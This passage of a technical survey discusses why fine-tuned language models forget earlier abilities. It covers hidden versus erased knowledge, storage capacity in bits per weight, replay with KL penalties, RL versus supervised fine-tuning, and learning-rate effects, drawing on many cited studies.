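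The prompt also has to be ordinary. Some researchers use a search algorithm to find a string of tokens that makes a model reveal knowledge its developers tried to remove. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, calculated that such a string can carry about 1,500 bits of information if it is 100 tokens long. The correct answers the string produced on a multiple-choice biology test amounted to about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could have contained them. They then built a string that raised another model's score on this test from 39.9% to 53.8%, although nobody had removed any knowledge from that model.

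### How new facts can hide old ones

Training on new facts can also hide old ones and then bring them back without any help. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small transformer facts about invented people, such as their home towns and employers. They split the possible answers into two halves and gave one group of people, A, answers only from the first half and another group, B, answers only from the second. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half.

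Recall of A's facts fell to 12%. But for 86% of those facts, the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half, so the right answer was mostly outranked by answers from the other half. As training on the new people continued, the model recovered many of A's facts, although it was never trained on A again. Recall then slowly declined. In a version of the transformer closer to a standard language model, recall of A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%.

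A much simpler network shows why this happens. Each fact has a *key*, a list of numbers that stands for the question, and the key of fact i is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ.

The part μ is the same in every fact's key, eᵢ is particular to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Training on a new fact moves the network's internal state for each old fact in proportion to the overlap between their keys. Because the eᵢ are nearly at right angles to each other, the overlap is about α for every pair. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, training pushes every old fact towards that part by about the same amount.

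The network rescales each internal state to a fixed length, so a large shared shift reduces the part particular to each fact. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, this shift interferes with them too, and training later reduces it. In the more standard transformer, subtracting the average change in the output scores at the worst point raised recall of A from 53% to 99%.

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a real language model with about a billion weights. Training it on facts about invented people cut its recall of 422 older facts from 87% to 28%. The change that training makes to a table of weights is a sum of simple patterns, each with a size called its *singular value*. Removing the largest pattern from the change to each table raised recall of the old facts to 77%, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Later in training, the same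 edit raised recall of the old facts from 38% to 70% but lowered recall of the new ones from 90% to 40%. So the change that hid the old facts was, at least in part, also helping the model recall the new ones.

Old facts don't always come back by themselves. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, the model's recall of the old facts kept falling even after it had learned every new one. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shared shift stayed useful because a product's name gives a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so training never undid the shift.

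### Repairing a model without retraining it

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repaired 14 fine-tuned models, each with 3 or 4 billion weights, by undoing most of the patterns in how fine-tuning changed the weights. They assumed that the few largest patterns carry the new skill and that the many small ones are noise from training. For a square weight matrix, they kept only the patterns with a singular value more than about 2.9 times the median and removed the rest.

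In the 30 cases where fine-tuning had lowered an unrelated benchmark score by at least 3 points, the repair reversed an average of 80.9% of the loss. Qwen3.5-4B's score in school mathematics had fallen from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions, and it returned to about 82%. The models kept 97.3% of their score on the new task, but only 73.1% of the unintended gains in the 55 cases where fine-tuning had raised unrelated scores. Safety also recovered only partly. In one Llama model, refusals of harmful requests had dropped from 88.0% to 75.5% and returned to 84.0%, while a measure of how harmful its answers were returned about halfway to its original level.

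These recoveries don't show that the fine-tuned models still had the abilities, because the method puts back part of the original weights. Restoring all the original weights would bring back even an ability that training had erased. But the results show that most of the damage was avoidable, since the models could do the new task nearly as well with a much simpler change to their weights.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, left the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attached a small network, about 0.13% of the model's size, that reads the model's internal states and adds a correction just before the output. A gate strengthens the correction for general prompts and weakens it for prompts from the new task. They first trained such networks for models fine-tuned on nine tasks, then used these to train another network to generate a repair for a model fine-tuned on a different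 task. Its only input was the difference between that model's activations and the original model's on 150 general prompts.

Repair raised the damaged models' average on 15 general tests from about 82% to 93.4% of the original, and the models kept 99.5% of their score on the new tasks. Recovery varied a lot between abilities, as these scores for two models trained to classify contract clauses show.

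| Test | Qwen: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Llama: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 55.0 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 28.1 | 28.4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 39.3 | 3.6 | 39.4 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 56.1 | 22.0 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 51.4 | 53.8 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 40.1 | 49.5 |

The repair fully restored Qwen's mathematics score, but Llama's MMLU score stayed close to guessing. On school science, the repaired Qwen scored 14 points higher than the original model, so the repair must have added something as well as restoring what was lost. Tang and colleagues had trained the repair networks on labelled questions, mostly from the same benchmarks, so the recovered scores mix old ability with new learning in unknown proportions.

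### Telling masking from displacement

A model can also recover an ability quickly when part of it has been erased. Long multiplication, for example, requires multiplying single digits, carrying and adding up columns. If training erased only the carrying, the model would fail nearly every problem, but a little practice could restore its accuracy because the other steps had survived. An experimenter who saw the quick recovery might wrongly conclude that nothing had been erased.

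Even random damage can look partly reversible. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested whether a simple mask could explain why fine-tuned models get worse at predicting ordinary web text. Yang divided all the output scores by a constant T and gave each common token v a fixed bonus or penalty b_v, so that its probability became proportional to exp(z_v/T + b_v), where z_v is its original score. Across 14 pairs of original and further-trained models, this correction reversed at most 36% of the added loss, and only about 1% in models trained on mathematics. Yang then added random noise to the weights of a small simulated model, and the correction reversed 29% of the damage even though there was no mask to remove. One likely reason is that making a damaged model less confident lowers the penalty for its mistakes without restoring any knowledge.

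Retraining meant to reveal hidden knowledge can also teach the model the answers. Feng and colleagues took a model released before a set of questions about fictional authors was written, so it could not have known the answers. When they trained it on some of the questions, it got significantly better at the others, evidently because the questions contained patterns that helped with guessing. But they also cite a much more convincing recovery, by Łucki and colleagues. A model trained to forget hazardous biology scored 29.9% on a multiple-choice test, not far above guessing. After training on five examples from the material it was meant to keep, it scored 62.4%, almost as high as the 64.4% it had scored before it was trained to forget.

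To measure how much survived, an experimenter can give the same brief retraining to the fine-tuned model, to a similar comparison model that never had the ability, and to the original, whose score may rise too. If their scores afterwards are F for the fine-tuned model, C for the comparison and O for the original, a rough estimate of the share that survived is

(F − C)/(O − C).

If the fine-tuned model recovers to 80%, the comparison model reaches 50% and the original model scored 90%, about three-quarters of the ability survived. Without the comparison model, the recovery to 80% would look nearly complete. In the multiplication example, the comparison model should be able to multiply single digits and add, but not carry. If the fine-tuned model recovers no faster than the comparison model, training probably overwrote the carrying.

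Comparing against a model that never had the ability can change the conclusion. In *UNO* (2025), researchers made image generators forget one kind of picture, then tested whether they relearned it more easily than a generator trained from scratch without those pictures could learn it. With photographs of faces, every treated generator relearned more than the untrained one learned, so traces of the old ability remained. With handwritten digits, every treated generator relearned less than the untrained one learned.

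Slow relearning is hard to interpret too. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned an artificial grammar and then trained on data with some of the rules deleted. The longer this training lasted, the more training steps the network later needed to start using the deleted rules again. The rules may have been fading from the weights, but the training also made the network less and less likely to use them, and reversing that takes steps even if the rules are intact.

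Training a second copy of a large model without one ability is too expensive, and it is hard to remove every trace of an ability such as arithmetic from the pretraining text. Invented facts avoid the problem, because a model that has never seen them can only guess. Zheng and colleagues taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Since one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, this retraining could restore the habit of answering but not any missing facts. Accuracy on the untouched half returned to nearly 100%, and it still reached 96% when they did the retraining at the end of the new training, so in this case almost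 all of the lost knowledge was hidden rather than erased.

### When old knowledge is really lost

The remaining 4% matters because overwriting is easiest to see in individual facts. Palit and colleagues found that, besides the shared shift, each new fact moves each old one a little in a slightly different direction. These small individual shifts build up, and nothing in the training reverses them. When the new answers came from both halves of the vocabulary, recall of all the old facts declined slowly rather than collapsing suddenly. The more standard transformer still recalled 94% of them after 1,000 steps.

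Preventing the shared shift does not stop this slow loss. Palit and colleagues prevented the collapse in the simple network by removing the shared part of the update at every step. But after 5,000 steps the network recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% when the shared part was left in. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts had a similarly limited effect on the others. It raised their lowest recall from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%.

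This suggests that skills should be easier to recover than isolated facts. Practising a few multiplication problems helps with all of them, but practising other people's birthdays won't restore a forgotten one. Llama's MMLU score may have hardly moved under HyperRepair because the facts were lost, though the repair could also have been too weak to uncover them.

Overwriting is also more plausible in small models and in models that have already stored about as much as they can. The 2-million-weight network that forgot addition while learning to reverse digits may be one of these. But Marek and colleagues found that forgetting still depends on how the model is optimised, even when it has enough capacity and its training penalises changes to its outputs on old data. So real overwriting doesn't prove that a model was full.

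## Does a model run out of room?

A model's *capacity* is the amount of information its weights can store, which experiments on small models put at roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with no spare capacity can store something new only by overwriting something old. If today's models are close to that limit, some forgetting is unavoidable however well developers train them.

### Measuring capacity in bits

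To measure storage, researchers need data that a model can't work out for itself. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it takes 11 bits to specify, and a sequence takes 704. A trained model gives each token a probability P, and a compression program that uses these probabilities needs about log₂(1/P) bits for the token. The amount stored is the saving,

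bits stored = Σ (11 − log₂(1/P)),

where the sum runs over every token in the training data. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has stored 10 of its 11 bits.

Researchers trained models with up to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of sequences. The models memorised small sets completely, but beyond a certain set size, the total amount they memorised stopped growing. This limit rose in proportion to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits of precision for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision was not used to store data. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best possible weights.

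Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got a lower figure using data closer to real knowledge. They trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with random birth dates, universities and employers, and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to recall these facts as accurately as each model did. Models of several designs stored about 2 bits per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times. After 100 repetitions, a GPT-2 model stored only about 1 bit per weight, so a model can be far from full because it has not been trained on its facts often enough.

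Measured capacity also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues argue that large models may hold much more than earlier estimates suggest. They tuned small transformers carefully and showed them each fact up to 40,000 times. As the number of facts grew, the main body of the network needed surprisingly few extra weights.

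However, each person or place in their data had its own token, so the table that holds a list of numbers for each token grew with the number of facts. At 49,920 facts, this table held 99% of the weights. When all the weights are counted, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight in the six largest datasets, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found. About 2 bits per weight is therefore still a reasonable estimate for facts.

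### The sum for 8 billion weights

A model with 8 billion weights can store 16 billion bits at 2 bits per weight, or 28.8 billion bits at 3.6 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so even 16 billion bits is a lot of room. A fixed reply to a trigger word should need only a tiny part of it.

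The same capacity looks small beside the pretraining data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per weight. Even at 3.6 bits per weight, the model could store only about one bit for every 520 tokens.

A model isn't full just because its training data contains more information than it can hold. A 2022 study of the Chinchilla model recommended training on about 20 tokens per weight to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. The small English models in one of Marek and colleagues' experiments finished pretraining with a loss of 3.2 nats, or 4.6 bits, per token. At that rate, 20 tokens contain more than 90 bits that the model could not predict. Each weight can hold less than 4 bits, so the model never stores most of this detail.

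*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) separates such unpredictable detail from the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. In a typical dataset, the structure is orders of magnitude smaller than the detail, but it grows with the amount of data because more text makes subtler patterns learnable. Longer pretraining therefore gives a model more patterns worth storing and more repetitions of each fact without adding weights, so the number of tokens per weight is a rough guide to how much room is left.

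A full model can also go on learning. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, predictions of unseen text got worse as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer memorise passages one by one has to share information between them, and so learns general patterns. A full model might likewise make room for a new behaviour by losing details that no benchmark tests.

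### English against Spanish

To test whether a lack of room causes forgetting, Marek and colleagues used a model small enough to fill. Its 6 million weights, at 2 to 3.6 bits each, can store at most about 2.7 megabytes. They first trained copies from scratch on different mixtures of English and Spanish until the copies stopped improving. No mixture produced a low loss in both languages, although the copies had seen both from the start.

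Marek and colleagues then trained two pretrained models of this size further on Spanish. One had seen 20 tokens per weight in pretraining, and the other had seen 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in all. To protect each model's English, they penalised any change in its predictions on text that the model had generated before the Spanish training. The model with the shorter pretraining improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The model with the longer pretraining could improve in Spanish only by losing English, and changing the strength of the penalty only changed how much Spanish it gained and how much English it lost.

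The model with the short pretraining started out worse at English and so had less to lose, which weakens this comparison. Another experiment addressed this by comparing models of different sizes that had all reached the same pretraining loss. The larger ones, which presumably had more spare capacity, forgot less.

In that experiment, training stopped when a model reached a target loss in Spanish or had gone through the data 100 times. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target, but forgetting was severe. With a strong penalty, the models forgot less, but the smallest ones failed to reach the target, as did models of 6 million weights with the longest pretraining.

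A model with spare room might also miss the target because the training method works badly. This is less likely for the 6-million-weight model, since training it from scratch on mixtures of the languages did not produce a good compromise either. Still, Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining loss, and did not measure how many bits the models had stored.

### Forgetting with room to spare

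The network with 2 million weights that forgot addition while learning to reverse digits had room for all four of its tasks. It kept all four once its training included examples generated by a frozen copy of itself. It had forgotten the earlier tasks only because nothing in the training protected them.

Replay provides that protection by adding a term to the *loss function*, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

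L = L_new + λ L_replay.

L_new is the loss on the new data, L_replay is a penalty calculated on old or self-generated text, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If λ is zero, training can change the model's old outputs by any amount without raising the loss, which is how the two-weight model came to answer 2 instead of 1.

One choice for L_replay is the ordinary next-token loss, which trains the model to predict the replayed text. Another is the KL divergence between the model's probabilities and those of a frozen copy made before the new training. When the frozen copy has written the replayed text, both choices push the model in the same direction on average, because

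KL = E[log P_old(x)] − E[log P_new(x)],

where E is the average over texts x written by the frozen copy. Training can't change the first term, and the second, with its minus sign, is the average next-token loss.

On a single example, the KL divergence and the next-token loss can have very different effects. Suppose the frozen copy continues "The sky is" with "blue" 60% of the time and "grey" 40% of the time, and the model in training has the same probabilities. The KL divergence is zero, so it causes no change. But if the replayed text continues with "grey", the next-token loss pushes the probability of "grey" above 40%. Examples with "blue" push it back down, but these changes cancel out only over many examples, so training with the next-token loss is noisier.

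With text from another source, they may not cancel at all. If the substitute text uses "grey" 90% of the time, next-token training will move the model towards 90%, changing the output that replay is meant to protect. The KL penalty still keeps the model at its original 40%, because the text supplies only the prompt and the frozen copy supplies the probabilities.

Marek and colleagues saw this problem when they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an assistant with about a billion weights, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary training made the model better at Verilog but worse on three tests of science and general knowledge. Next-token training on substitute text from the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, increased the forgetting. A KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated it.

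A KL penalty on text written by Llama itself worked equally well. This is useful because most developers of open models do not release their pretraining data. Marek and colleagues gave Llama only the marker that opens a text, and it produced material much like pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, an article about Cinderella and some Python code, even though an assistant learns to write answers and not the prompts that come before them.

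In another experiment, they pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of general text and then trained it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary training taught it the mathematics well but caused forgetting. The model forgot least with a KL penalty, whether the replayed text was real or generated by the model, and next-token replay did almost as well. LoRA learned less of the mathematics than full training and forgot more of the general text, so learning less does not guarantee forgetting less. But all the methods used the same very low learning rate, which may not have suited LoRA.

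The learning rate affects forgetting even when the model has room. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on English until they reached a set loss, then on Spanish until they reached the same loss. A high rate for English and a low rate for Spanish each reduced forgetting, with or without replay. Lowering the Spanish rate eventually stopped helping, and halving it then only doubled the number of steps. With replay, they could use a high rate for Spanish and reach the target loss much sooner, with little forgetting.

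Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can help a model learn a new task, even though it uses some of the training on old material. They mixed general text into the training on the new task without increasing the total number of training steps. With the best mixture, the new data was as effective as 1.87 times as much new data without replay for following instructions, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

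In one run, the 1% of pretraining text that Bethune and colleagues mixed in came to only about 600,000 tokens by the time the model reached its best score on the new data. But a model trained repeatedly on too little pretraining text starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting the rest.

### Forced and unprotected forgetting

These results support a distinction between *forced* and *unprotected* forgetting. Forgetting is forced if the model's weights can't hold both the old abilities and the new one, and unprotected if they could but nothing in the training objective rewards the model for keeping its old outputs.

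Developers can check whether a model has run out of room by training it with a KL penalty at several strengths. If one strength gives good results on both old and new tasks, the model had room, as Llama did for Verilog. If every strength improves one set of tasks only by making the other worse, the model may be full. Training a fresh copy on everything together then helps to rule out a problem with the training method. The 6-million-weight model with 17,000 tokens per weight failed both tests.

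Forgetting can easily look like a lack of room when nothing is done to prevent it. Bethune and colleagues suggest that small models forget more because they have to divide their capacity between tasks, while larger ones can learn a new task and keep most of what they knew. But by their formula, 1% replay prevents much of the forgetting at any model size, so even in small models much of it was avoidable.

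### What long pretraining does to later learning

Longer pretraining can improve a base model but make it worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, trained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the version trained on more tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks. The paper found no such effect in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 tokens per weight.

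Springer and colleagues propose that this happens because long pretraining makes the weights more fragile, though a shortage of room could also explain it. They added random noise to the weights of small models and found that the same amount of noise did more damage the longer the models had been pretrained. Competition for space would not explain that damage, because noise contains nothing to learn.

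They explain the fragility with a simple linear network that has d inputs and learns patterns one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise with variance γ² in the weights then adds at least 2dγ²σ. So if the weights will be disturbed later, learning a pattern can lower the final loss only when σ is greater than 2dγ². Long pretraining adds weaker and weaker patterns, and eventually the noise adds more loss than learning them removed. Replay could help show whether a model is fragile or full, because a KL penalty should protect a fragile model that still has room but can't create room in a full one.

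Long training can also slow later learning, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested this in models with 5 to 314 million weights. The models were trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and the cycle was repeated many times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly it learned. At first, training on other languages helped the larger models, but eventually every model learned more slowly. Three small models trained on all eight languages at once also slowed down, so sudden changes of language were not the only cause.

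Larger models lasted longer. The point at which learning began to slow followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83,

where P is the number of weights, leaving out the token table, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. For a billion weights, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues predict a slowdown after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion, after about 9 trillion. The same formula gives about 10 trillion for 8 billion weights, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3 8B. This prediction is shaky, because it concerns a model 25 times larger than any they tested. The slowdown was also fairly small in their larger models, and none of the internal changes they measured fully explained it.

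Models with the same number of weights and training tokens can also differ in how well they learn later, so the number of tokens per weight is only a rough guide. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, studied *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly throughout training. More weight decay in pretraining led to larger gains from fine-tuning, and some models that were worse after pretraining were better after fine-tuning.

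### How far the results carry to larger models

Marek and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with at most 46 million weights, and only the Verilog experiment used a model with about a billion. The table compares the pretraining of their two English and Spanish models with that of well-known open models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the open models' figures come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of published models.

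| Model | Weights | Pretraining tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, long pretraining | 6 million | 17,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 1,875 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33 billion | 554 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 22 |
| Small model, short pretraining | 6 million | 20 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 16 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use only a small part of their weights for any one token. They were trained on 400 and 484 tokens, respectively, for each weight in use, but the total number of weights is probably a better guide to how much they can store. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models of this kind that used less than a tenth of their weights at a time, and their capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary models of the same total size.

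By this measure, the largest open models are much closer to the small model that learned Spanish without losing English than to the one that ran out of room, so learning a narrow behaviour is unlikely to make them forget much. The risk is greater for small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run, some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight. The risk may also be growing for other models, since training data per weight in use has risen 3.1-fold a year in open models since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

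The forgetting that occurs when training does nothing to preserve old abilities is more likely to carry over to large models, because the training objective causes it even when a model has room to spare. Marek and colleagues found it in models with 2 million, 205 million and a billion weights, and replay largely prevented it at all three sizes. Replay should also work in much larger models if they have room, but these experiments did not test that.

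## Does the training method decide how much is lost?

A model with spare capacity can still forget a lot, and how much it forgets depends partly on the training method. Several studies have found that reinforcement learning (RL) damages old abilities much less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even when both teach the new task equally well. Later work suggests that part of this gap comes from the settings researchers used for SFT, especially how far each training step moved the weights.

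### RL and SFT at the same score

For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an assistant with 3 billion weights, to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or choose the right call to a software tool. A method can seem to preserve general abilities simply because it taught the model little, so they trained dozens of versions with different settings. For each method, they compared only the versions with the best combinations of new-task and general scores.

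In the SFT runs, the model learned from answers that stronger models had written. In the RL runs, it wrote 64 answers to each question, and a program marked each one right or wrong. The RL method, *GRPO*, makes an answer more probable if it scores above the average for that question and less probable if it scores below. Nothing in the training penalised the model for moving away from its original outputs.

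With RL, scores on six general tests hardly changed as the model got better at a new task. With SFT they fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain on the task came with a large loss on the tests. When a robot-control model with 7 billion weights learned to pick up a can, RL also preserved more of its ability to open and close drawers than SFT did.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same difference in four Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion weights. They also tried SFT on correct answers each model had written before training, and even this caused more forgetting than RL for a similar gain.

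### Two ways to get a task right

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its original behaviour. Many tasks have several equally good solutions, some much closer than others to what the model already does.

Suppose a user asks for a prime number between 4 and 8. The original model answers "5", "7" or "6", and only "6" is wrong. Two trained models both get the question right every time:

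| Model | "5" | "7" | "6" | Accuracy | KL divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 2.30 |

The new probabilities come first in the divergence used here. It is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.69 for model A and ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 for model B.

SFT produces model B if all the example answers are "7". RL starts from the model's own answers. In 1,000 tries, the original model outputs "5" about 400 times, "7" about 100 times and "6" about 500 times. Discarding the wrong answer, "6", leaves "5" and "7" in a ratio of four to one, as in model A.

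Of all the models that are always right, model A is the closest to the original. Any such model's divergence from the original is ln(1/0.5) plus its divergence from model A. The first term depends only on the original's accuracy, and the second is zero only for model A itself.

The theorem in *RL's Razor* extends this argument to a whole training run. It models RL as repeatedly keeping the current model's correct answers and then fitting the model to them as closely as possible. Under certain conditions, this process leads to the model that diverges least from the original among all models that always answer correctly.

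Real training meets those conditions only roughly. The theorem assumes that the set of models that training can reach has a convenient mathematical shape, which is generally not true of neural networks. In the example, ordinary RL updates would also favour "5" because it appears in more of the samples, so the ratio could drift above four to one. The theorem also covers only closeness on the new task, and the claim that closeness protects old abilities rests on experiments.

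### How well distance predicts forgetting

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues studied the problem in a three-layer network. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Any label with the right parity counted as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labelled "0" or "8". They then trained the network further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

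When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence on the digits, the RL and SFT runs fell on a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. No measure of how far the weights had moved accounted for more than 58%. In the language models, a similar curve accounted for 71%. They attribute the remaining variation to noise in their estimates, but other causes could also contribute.

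The researchers also used the small network to test whether RL was necessary to reduce forgetting. For each image, they calculated the mix of correct labels closest to the network's original output, then used labels drawn from that mix for SFT. The network forgot even less with this version of SFT than with RL. In another test, SFT on answers from an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the choice of training answers than on the algorithm.

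RL also differs from SFT by making wrong answers less probable. To separate the two effects, researchers trained the chemistry model with a form of RL that used only correct answers, and the model forgot as little as it did with full RL. Using another model's wrong answers as bad examples caused about as much forgetting as SFT. So the benefit seems to come from training on the model's own current outputs, called *on-policy* training.

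Chen and colleagues' experiments complicate the explanation. The example arrived at model A by filtering the original model's answers for correctness, but in their experiments SFT on such answers still caused substantial forgetting. Forgetting fell a lot when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This may be because a fixed set of long answers covers only a tiny part of what the model might write, so repeated training pushes it towards those particular sentences.

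They also found a case in which RL forgets more than SFT. They represented a model's outputs as a single bell curve centred on the old behaviour, then trained it towards a new one. For the same gain, SFT lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old behaviour and RL lost 0.70. When they used two bell curves, one for each behaviour, SFT lost 0.12 and RL lost very little, because RL could move the second curve without moving the first. Large language models are probably more like the second case, since they already produce many kinds of output.

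### Damage to attention heads

KL divergence measures only a model's outputs. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions and then studied its *attention heads*, the internal parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

To find the heads that matter for an answer, they ran the model on a question and on an altered version of it, for example with the answer options swapped. They then mixed each head's activations from the two runs:

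mixed activation = (1 − m) × activation on the original question + m × activation on the altered one.

Each head has its own number m, between 0 and 1. A search procedure adjusts these numbers to make the model give the answer to the altered question while swapping as few heads as possible. The heads that end up with m near 1 form the *circuit* for the task. The measure of damage is the share of the original model's circuit that is missing from the trained model's.

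The original circuit had 297 heads, about half of the model's heads. After SFT the circuit had about 265 heads, including 52% of the original ones, while after RL it had about 296, including 68%. In the runs with the highest chemistry scores, SFT kept 63.5% of the original circuit after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two, while RL kept 69.8% and then 72.5%. The model trained with RL learned chemistry more slowly and gained less, but kept more of its general ability.

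It did so even though its KL divergence from the original was larger than that of the SFT model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that KL divergence alone may not reliably predict forgetting. However, they measured KL divergence on general tests, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task, so the two results do not directly conflict. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started their RL run from the SFT model, so it shows the effect of RL after SFT, not of RL alone.

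The head counts also need caution. Each circuit contains about half of the heads, so a random choice of heads would include about 46% of the original circuit after SFT and 51% after RL. The SFT figure of 52% is therefore not far above chance. Searching the unchanged model twice would show how much two circuits differ without further training. The circuits are also specific to chemistry questions, so a changed circuit may mean only that the model has found a new way to do chemistry. Preserved heads are a plausible reason why RL causes less forgetting, but this one experiment is weak evidence for it.

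### Smaller training steps

A small change in the learning rate, the size of each training step, can matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three small models by SFT on about 10,000 medical calculations with worked solutions. The table gives percentage scores at a low learning rate (10⁻⁶) and at one five times higher. The general score is an average over tests of mathematics, coding and following instructions.

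| Model | Medical, low rate | Medical, high rate | General, low rate | General, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |

On average, the higher rate raised scores on the medical task by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31 points. A developer who looked only at the medical scores would probably have chosen the higher rate.

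Lin and colleagues also derived a limit on the damage. For a fixed improvement Δ on the new task, the rise in loss on old text is at most

k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ,

where λ grows with the learning rate and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. A lower rate shrinks only the second term, which fits their finding that it does not always prevent forgetting. In their analysis, most of the danger comes from tokens that the model considers very unlikely. When they trained models to give only a product label, without any reasoning, there were fewer such tokens and the models tolerated a higher rate.

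Some new tasks consist largely of unlikely tokens. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about invented authors, which no model could have predicted. Ordinary SFT raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these facts from 53.5% to 83.5% but lowered its general scores by 9.6 points on average. A low learning rate reduced that drop to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%.

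Their solution, called FINCH, changes the learning rate during training. Far from its target, a model has a high loss and large gradients, so a step of a given learning rate can do more damage. They proved that the forgetting in one step is at most roughly proportional to

learning rate × √(current training loss).

FINCH keeps this product constant by dividing a base rate by the square root of a running average of the loss. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. Training therefore takes small steps early on, when the loss on the new material is highest, and larger ones later, up to a fixed maximum.

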